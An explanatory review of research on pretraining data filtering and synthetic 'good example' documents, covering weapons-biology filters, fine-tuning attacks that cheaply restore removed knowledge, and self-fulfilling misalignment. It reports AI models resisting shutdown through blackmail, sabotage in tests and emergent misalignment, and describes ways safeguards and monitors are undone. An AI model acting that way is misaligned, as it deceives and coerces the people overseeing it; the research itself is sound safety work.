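Sam and colleagues found that the best time to start depends on how the developer will use the model. With SafeBeam, including tags from the beginning worked best. Early tags also helped a probe separate safe from harmful text in the model's activations, which fits Li and colleagues' findings with 4chan. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest base models. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may integrate safety lessons more deeply once it has learned basic language skills, but they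 did not test this.

The safe-only model also did worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. It answered 6.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the extra text from the start. Averaged over seven tests, the difference was only about one point. These models are weak by current standards, and none of the experiments on toxic text described here used a model with more than 1.7 billion parameters for its main comparison of training data.

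### When a model can refuse what it has never read

EleutherAI's researchers, who removed text related to biological weapons, suspect that removing bad examples can backfire for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not for dangerous knowledge. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude, so removing examples of rudeness leaves it able to be rude but less able to recognise rudeness. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument for keeping bad examples to text about misaligned AI.

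Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the distinction with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical text from pretraining, then fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer all others. Refusal was easier to teach to a model that had learned little medicine. When they replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder, the model refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, but refused other questions hardly more often.

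Rathi and Radford suggest that the model can solve this task easily by distinguishing words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This method doesn't work for toxic text, which consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model has to learn what makes a particular use of them abusive.

The method of removal made a large difference. Dropping whole medical documents instead led the model to refuse ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. This may be because the remaining documents still contained some medical words, which would make familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart. Even the better method gave only coarse control, because the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train one to refuse both subjects but would struggle to give it different rules for each.

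## Weapons-related biology: removing a subject altogether

The case for removing text, instead of giving it a low weight, is strongest when the text teaches something dangerous. A filter for weapons-related biology is meant to leave the model unable to help, whereas a filter for insults or for text about AI affects attitudes more than skills. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the parameters, and anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune the refusals away. EleutherAI argues that a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help even if it never refuses.

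### A filter that removed one document in twelve

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering. The filters targeted biology related to weapons research but not dangerous in itself, so they could publish the models and most of their methods.

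The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on the target subject. It flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Because more than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, using both stages throughout increased training compute by only 0.83%.

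EleutherAI preferred removing too much to removing too little. The classifier scored documents from 0 to 1, and the usual threshold for removal was 0.0105. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

One of the best versions used the word list alone for pretraining and both stages for midtraining, where filtering removed 4.96% of documents. To keep the amount of science in the mix roughly constant, EleutherAI replaced these with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This version combined removal with upsampling of the harmless text most similar to the removed text.

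### What the filtered models no longer knew

EleutherAI measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers made two stricter versions. One kept 868 questions that other language models could not answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, without showing it the options together.

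| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to roughly chance on the version of the test where they couldn't compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at taking tests, which no biology filter would remove. EleutherAI offers a similar explanation for why an attack on the models' activations worked on the multiple-choice version but not on the other version.

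The side effects were small, with the MMLU score falling by 0.1 points when the classifier was used in midtraining. The higher average in that row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The models were also modest. EleutherAI stopped at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had reached 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, only a little above the score for picking the longest answer. A stronger model would have more dangerous and useful knowledge to lose.

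EleutherAI also tried adding false text to the corpus. A language model rewrote the 24,453 papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and the researchers mixed the results into the midtraining data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough of the subject's vocabulary from the false papers to guess better, and that the errors did not produce a coherent false belief because they were invented separately for each document.

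### Anthropic's classifier and its threshold

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting harmful text, from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify each document. They had no labelled data to test these on, so they used a model to write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents found with the share of flagged documents that are harmful.) A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and used little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

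The filters' ranking by F1 score did not carry over to pretraining. Filtering with the small model alone worked, but when the researchers combined it with Claude's verdicts in a two-step filter, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. Real web pages probably differ from documents written for a test, so a developer who chose a filter by its F1 score could have picked one that did nothing.

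The threshold sets how much harmless text the developer is willing to lose. Lowering it removes more harmful documents and more ordinary science with them, and chemistry and biology suffered first when the filter was too aggressive. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Because guessing scores 25%, they report the fall as a share of the lead over guessing:

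$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = 1-\frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The margin of error was 0.4 points on each score, so the true fall could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. By the same measure, EleutherAI's best filter cut the lead by 50% on multiple choice and by 84% when the answers were scored separately. The comparison is rough, because the questions, models and filters all differed. A drop of 2.9 points is small for a safeguard against weapons, and Anthropic's model did poorly on the material even without filtering.

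### Removing passages instead of documents

Filtering whole documents involves a tradeoff between losing useful text and leaving dangerous text in. In a made-up example, a corpus holds 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Ten are medical papers with 800 medical tokens each, and the other 90 mention medicine in passing, with 20 medical tokens each. Dropping the ten papers removes 8,000 medical tokens and 2,000 harmless ones, but leaves 1,800 medical tokens, or 18% of the total, in the other 90 documents. Removing those as well would mean dropping the entire corpus. A perfect token-level filter would remove all 9,800 medical tokens and nothing else.

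Models can learn a surprising amount from scattered fragments of text. In explaining why they filtered tokens, Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They tested two methods, using medicine as a stand-in subject. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text readable, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from their context.

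They tested models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that filtered out 3% to 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, token-level filtering did less damage to biology, the most closely related subject they wanted to keep. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token-level filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to near chance and slightly reduced biology scores, but had no effect on other subjects. When asked common health questions, these models gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

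Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford measure this as a slowdown, which is how many times more compute a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times for document filtering and more than 7,000 times for token removal.

A simple model shows why the slowdown grows. Suppose the loss on medical text falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-a}$ without a filter and more slowly, as $C^{-b}$, with one. An unfiltered model then matches the filtered one using only $C^{b/a}$, so

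$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C^{b/a}} = C^{\,1-b/a}$$

If $b$ is half of $a$, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the slowdown by ten. The filtered model keeps getting better at medicine but falls further behind the unfiltered one.

The figure of 7,000 needs some caution because it probably depends on extending the curve for unfiltered models beyond the ones Rathi and Radford trained. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so their smallest, with 61 million parameters, would have needed only roughly 900 times less compute than their largest. The comparison with document filtering is more convincing than the exact number.

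### When the labels are wrong

Nobody has a perfect list of dangerous tokens. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample using features inside an existing language model that respond to medical text, then trained a small classifier on those labels to process the corpus. When they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, the first few errors did the most damage. This fits the French example, where a small amount of leaked text had a large effect.

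Their remedy is to lower the threshold until the filter catches nearly everything medical, and accept that it also removes a lot of ordinary text. Larger models can learn the ordinary subjects from the remaining text, because those subjects appear in so many places. Performance is still somewhat worse on all subjects, and a larger model costs more. EleutherAI's very low threshold follows the same reasoning.

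A token classifier trained only on whether each whole document was medical did nearly as well as one trained on token labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels could also outperform that classifier, whereas document classifiers did worse than the one they learned from. These results matter for a subject like weapons, where experts may have time to label only a few documents.

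The refusal tests with hidden medical tokens showed that filtering tokens need not make later safety training harder. Models trained with loss masking alone refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. A model can apparently recognise a subject it has learned very little about, since a linear probe distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. The gap was smaller in larger models.

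### Attacks on filtered language models

Filtering helps little if an attacker can easily teach the model the removed knowledge. EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on the same 24,453 papers it had used to build the filter, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The papers came from the same source as the test questions, so this was close to training for the test. The filtered models improved but, according to EleutherAI, were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

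The filtered models were compared with models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. They even regained the knowledge after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but not filtering.

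Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They compared their models with RMU, an unlearning method that turns a finished model's activations on an unwanted subject into noise. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, they counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many as RMU, loss masking three times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. If those ratios carry over to weapons-related text, filtering individual tokens is worth the effort, but removing whole documents adds little protection beyond RMU's.

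### Protein models recovered for less than $80

The most direct evidence against the durability of filtering comes from models trained on proteins instead of text. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. They can help with drug design, but they could also help someone working on a dangerous virus. Their developers typically release the weights and have relied on filtering for safety. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

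Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute. They trained some models on every protein in a large public database and others on versions without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins.

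One test measured how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, compared with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gain was almost the same, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. As in medicine, filtering became more effective as model size increased because the unfiltered models improved faster.

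However, the averages obscure large differences between virus families. About three quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's loss of ability to predict viral sequences came from a single family, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best. Widening the filter also had diminishing returns. In models with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins made the effect on viral sequences only 1.6 times as large, though performance on other proteins barely changed.

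Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. Models of every size caught up with their unfiltered counterparts in predicting viral sequences. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics chip and cost $47 to $79. The models became slightly worse on other proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker.

Larger models did need more compute to recover. Models with up to 35 million parameters had recovered by the first check, while the largest needed at least three times as much compute as the one with 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once. They also used fewer training steps than the original models of this type, and longer training might have widened the gap an attacker has to close.

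*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports similar problems. Fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases, and a simple linear probe could extract some dual-use information (with both beneficial and harmful uses) from the models' existing representations.

### Why the results on durability differ

Comparing the attacks makes the two studies look less contradictory. The compute for EleutherAI's attack and the number of tokens in the protein attack are estimated from each model's size. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

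| | EleutherAI | Maiwald and colleagues, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million | 0.8–1.3 billion |
| Fine-tuning compute | about 13 exaFLOPs | 14–24 exaFLOPs |
| Fine-tuning cost | about $50 | $47–79 |
| Result | Below the unfiltered model | Level with the unfiltered model |

The attacks cost about the same, but the protein model trained on roughly three or four times as many tokens. The token counts are only loosely comparable, because an amino acid isn't equivalent to a word. Still, EleutherAI's models might also have caught up if the attack had gone on longer. Maiwald and colleagues, who give the $50 estimate, say the 10,000 steps were enough to recover the lost performance, while EleutherAI reports that the models were still behind. Even if EleutherAI is right, the filter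 withstood only about $50 of computing, and EleutherAI says that an attacker who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

Finding the data may be the harder problem for an attacker. The protein sequences are mostly public and already sorted by virus, so anyone can download what the filter removed. For text, an attacker has to find the relevant documents and judge their quality. EleutherAI says the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents could be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how good the collection would need to be, and an attacker who found a leaked or ready-made one would only have to pay for computing.

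The results also depend on the measure used. EleutherAI counts a filtered model as resistant if it stays below the unfiltered model, even if it has closed most of the gap, whereas Maiwald and colleagues asked whether the filtered model caught up. EleutherAI also tested knowledge of particular facts, while the protein study and Rathi and Radford mainly measured how well models predicted text or sequences, which can improve quickly once a model has picked up common patterns. This may explain why document filtering looked much more robust in EleutherAI's test than in Rathi and Radford's. Neither kind of test measures whether a model could help someone cause harm.

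Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a fraction of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. A difference in accounting may also explain this disagreement. Rathi and Radford's larger models had trained on more text, which makes any given amount of fine-tuning a smaller fraction, whereas Maiwald and colleagues' protein models had all trained on the same amount of data.

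### A model that can look things up

The main objection to filtering is that it doesn't affect search results. Many models now work with search tools, so a capable model can look up information that was removed from its training data.

EleutherAI tested a simple version of this. A language model wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subject, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

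This is strong evidence that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading. It is weaker evidence about research, where a model would have to find the right sources, notice which ones are wrong and combine them. Background knowledge should matter more there, and a filtered model might be at a real disadvantage. That disadvantage could shrink as models get better at research, but none of these experiments used a model large enough to tell. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in its prompt, or from the few that slipped through the filter.

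EleutherAI replies that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. This argument holds for isolated facts, but it is less reassuring for a novice who can find a paper and can't understand it, since language models are good at explaining papers.

### Filtering as one layer among several

EleutherAI proposes combining filtering with other safeguards. One of these, circuit breaking, helps when the prompt contains an abstract, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject whether the information comes from memory or from the prompt. Models with both protections resisted answering even when given the abstract. However, no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, which is a serious weakness for a model that anyone can download.

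A company that runs the model on its own servers can also control the search tool, check what users ask, and give only vetted researchers access to a database on the restricted subject. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a monitor more text to check for problems.

Filtering can add protection even alongside a monitor meant to stop the model from using what it finds. A good enough monitor would also stop an unfiltered model, but monitors sometimes fail. If one misses 1% of harmful requests, and filtering makes the model useless for 70% of those, only 0.3% get useful help. This benefit depends on the two safeguards failing separately. If the trick that gets past the monitor also lets the model search freely, the model can look up what was filtered out, and the filter may hardly reduce the 1%.

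The developer also has to decide how much biology to remove. A narrow filter may leave enough related material for a model to work out what was removed, while a broad one makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted a second version for vetted laboratories would have to train it separately, or at least train the filtered model further on the removed text.

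The post describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds a group of extra neurons to every layer of the network for each restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it can use everything it has already learned, but only the virology neurons change. Deleting those neurons afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text. With four subjects, each switched on or off, a single training run yields 16 versions of the model.

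In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM suppressed the restricted subjects and resisted a small amount of hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in any of its Claude models. GRAM also would not stop a model from looking the subject up. As with filtering, someone must decide which text counts as virology, and Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

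## Text about AI: removing bad examples or adding good ones

Developers filter weapons-related biology to limit what a model can do, but the concern with text about AI is how the model will behave. Web corpora contain film scripts about murderous computers, papers about deceptive models and essays predicting that advanced AI will seize power. If most of the AIs in a corpus are treacherous, a model might act like one of them when a developer tells it that it is an AI.

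Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, urged AI companies in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) to test for this effect and to act quickly if they find it. Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

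### How stories about AI could shape an assistant

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers a mechanism. A base model can write as many different characters, and in their account each post-training example works as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. With only two kinds of AI character, loyal and treacherous, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{treacherous}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{loyal}\mid\text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{treacherous})}{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{loyal})}\times\frac{P(\text{treacherous})}{P(\text{loyal})}$$

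The ratio on the far right comes from pretraining and depends on how often each kind of AI appears in the corpus. The ratio before it comes from post-training and compares how likely each kind of AI is to give the answers in the examples.

Suppose 40% of the AIs in a corpus are treacherous, so the odds that the assistant is treacherous start at 2 to 3. A treacherous AI would presumably answer a question about recipes just as a loyal one would, so recipe questions don't change the odds, however many there are. The developer then adds an example in which the assistant accepts being shut down. If loyal AIs do this 90% of the time and treacherous ones 10%, the odds fall to 2 to 27, or a probability of about 7%. On this account, stories about AI matter most in situations that post-training didn't cover.

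Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Training on descriptions of an AI can therefore change how a model behaves, at least for a simple habit.

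Anthropic's models also sometimes echo fiction. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about a secret goal that it should be careful not to reveal, and the model completed the sentence with the goal of making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this answer. But the researchers had already supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result is better evidence of where the model gets its details than of a wish to make paperclips.

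It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour is explained by the characters it plays. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. It assigned a likelihood of 88% to the outcome that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other, even though it was writing as the user, not the Assistant. The base model typically had no such preference. Post-training may therefore change more than the Assistant character, and better stories about AI might not affect those other parts of the model.

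### Four models with different text about AI

Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, ran the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment for *Alignment Pretraining*. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on about 50 billion more:

- The unfiltered model had the ordinary amount of text about AI.
- The filtered model had almost none.
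- A third model had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly.
- A fourth had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving well.

The filter was a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Repeats of the remaining text replaced the removed documents. Some terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", triggered removal on their own. Others did so only in pairs, such as "robot" and "dangerous" appearing anywhere in the same document.

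Geodesic designed the list to catch all 230 documents hand-labelled as being about hostile AI or similar conflicts, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. Like C4's word list, it therefore removed a lot of harmless text, including a report on a university discussion of military ethics. The filtered model shows the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, rather than only stories about hostile AI.

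Language models wrote nearly 15 million documents for the other two models' training data, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it chose and why it avoided the alternative. The good or bad documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question described the model as an AI and offered it two options. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions (64%), with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each question. The remaining 1,503 questions, from the textbook,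 had no matching documents.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matching documents | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
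| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

In the base models, adding good examples worked much better than removing nearly everything about AI. The benefit carried over to the held-out questions, but the harm from the bad examples didn't. Combining filtering with good examples gave the lowest rate on the matching questions, 4%. After post-training, however, its advantage over good examples alone shrank to two percentage points. Geodesic concludes that the extra benefit doesn't justify the trouble of filtering and the loss of useful text.

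The synthetic documents had a surprisingly large effect for 1% of the tokens, since the blocklist flagged about nine times as much text. If the model simply averaged over all the text about AI, adding 1% about perfectly behaved AIs to the 9.3% that led to a rate of 45% would only lower the rate to about 41%. But most web pages that mention AI don't describe one deciding whether to deceive its developers. The synthetic documents may have outweighed the flagged text because they were nearly the only text on situations like those in the test.

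### How much of this is guessing

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is hard to interpret. If a model guesses on a fraction $g$ of the questions and picks the misaligned option on a fraction $m$ of the rest, its overall rate is

$$\frac{g}{2}+(1-g)\,m$$

With $g=0.9$ and $m=0$, this comes to 45%. The unfiltered base model could therefore have guessed nine times out of ten and chosen well the rest of the time. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list. Because the researchers asked every question in both orders, this tendency also pushes the rate towards 50%.

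Guessing is a less natural explanation for the filter's effect, because a model that knows nothing about AI should guess more often and score closer to 50%, but the filtered model moved further from 50%. On a separate personality test, the filtered model did move closer to chance, which made it look more manipulative and psychopathic than the unfiltered model. Geodesic attributes this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI should behave.

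Guessing can't explain rates well above 50%. When the researchers added the bad documents only after midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned option 73.5% of the time. Even if it chose the aligned option only when guessing, it must have chosen the misaligned option for its content on at least 47% of the questions. On the held-out questions the rate was 68%. These results are the study's most convincing evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, more convincing than the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models.

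The test is narrow. The same model wrote all the questions to the same pattern, and the better option is easy to spot. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions clearly separate good behaviour from bad, but a model can do well just by learning that an AI in this kind of document picks the obedient option. It might still behave differently during a long task, where nobody lists the options. The Geodesic models weren't capable enough to test on such tasks.

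The held-out questions only partly address this problem. They test whether the models apply what they learned to new situations, but the format is familiar and the topics are the same. Midtraining also included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models how to answer them.

The good documents often describe the misaligned option, explain its appeal and then show the AI rejecting it. A model trained on them therefore gets more information about misaligned behaviour in training than the filtered model does. Geodesic compares this to work on toxic text, in which models trained on some 4chan posts became easier to detoxify. Separating the effect of the example from the effect of the information would require training another model on documents that describe good choices without the temptation.

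### What survived post-training

All four models went through the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training didn't erase the advantage of the good examples, but its safety examples mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not with deception or power-seeking by an AI. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking could probably narrow the gap.

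The model with bad examples ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one (21% against 34%). Geodesic suggests that, as with the 4chan posts, early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target. This didn't happen when the bad documents came late in training. The next table shows misalignment rates on questions with matching documents, before and after post-training.

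| When the documents were added | Good documents | Bad documents |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45%, then 34% | 45%, then 34% |
| Throughout | 9%, then 9% | 51%, then 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6%, then 14% | 67%, then 42% |
| After midtraining | 1%, then 9% | 74%, then 43% |

Documents added late in training had the largest effect on base models, whether the documents were good or bad. The two late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that had it throughout. With good documents, the cheapest version did as well after post-training as the one with 5.5 billion tokens. Geodesic paid about $500 per billion tokens for part of this text, so a similar set of 500 million tokens might cost about $250. A developer could test such text by adding it to a finished base model, without repeating all of pretraining.

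The results for the bad documents are harder to explain. The model that saw them throughout pretraining and midtraining became markedly less misaligned during the first part of midtraining, while it was still training on them at the same rate. It should have learned at least as much from them as the model that saw them only in midtraining. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up that would account for this drop. They trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between rows.

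The 9% is also less impressive when compared with results from public models. With the same instruction, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned option 8% of the time and Olmo 3 7B 13%, although neither was trained on Geodesic's documents. The Olmo models are more capable and had more extensive training, including reinforcement learning. Stronger models may need less help from such documents, or the documents might improve the Olmo models too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments on a model similar to o4-mini. It points out that Geodesic had not tested whether the method works for frontier models, whether its effects survive reasoning training or whether it affects behaviour on realistic tasks.

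### The cost to other abilities

Adding good documents about AI lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to 45% when Geodesic used them throughout training, and to 47% when it added them late. Removing text about AI lowered the average by only one point.

Some scores fell further than the averages. The model with good documents added throughout training lost 11 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 11 on school science questions. The late versions kept most of their science score but lost six points on MMLU. The model with bad documents added throughout also lost 12 points on physical reasoning, so stories about well-behaved AIs probably didn't cause the drop on that test. The synthetic text may have disrupted a corpus that others had already tuned to such benchmarks, or scores may vary that much between training runs. Geodesic couldn't afford to repeat the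 runs to find out, because each model cost about $35,000 to train.

### What the good examples did not prevent

The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned. For example, the model with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. None of the four corpora consistently did better than the others.

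Harmless fine-tuning was less of a problem. After further training on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the models mostly kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. This training didn't pull them back towards their pretraining habits, as other researchers had predicted it would. But a developer can't rely on the good examples if someone trains the model on harmful answers.

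### Anthropic's constitution and stories

Anthropic has tried adding good examples to the training data of much larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one version, the model learns that an employee is about to decommission it, and has emails that reveal the employee's affair. The researchers suspected that safety training didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own, because it then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and that the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories.

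Results from a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research supported this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer acting as the character that safety training had shaped.

Kutasov and colleagues trained existing models further on synthetic documents and then on a set of ordinary conversations. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AIs that follow it. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on the stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

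The stories narrated a character's reasons and state of mind, including how it set boundaries or dealt with criticism. Many described only difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

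Geodesic had much less success with general stories. It rewrote public-domain novels to include a good AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, but models trained on these did far worse on its test than models trained on documents written around the test's own scenarios. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters may not be able to apply the story's lesson to a situation where an AI could escape its developers' control. Anthropic's models are more capable, and their post-training may have made them better at connecting a story with their own behaviour.

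Anthropic also got good results from training on chats, provided they contained reasons. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 million tokens of examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered its average misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better. A developer with a limited budget might do better to start with such conversations than with millions of stories.

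The documents' benefits lasted when Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This was a fairly gentle test because the rewards pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, whereas Opus 4 did up to 96% of the time. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. In situations unlike those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models. The perfect scores of Opus 4.5 and its successors are better evidence, though Anthropic had changed many other parts of their training.

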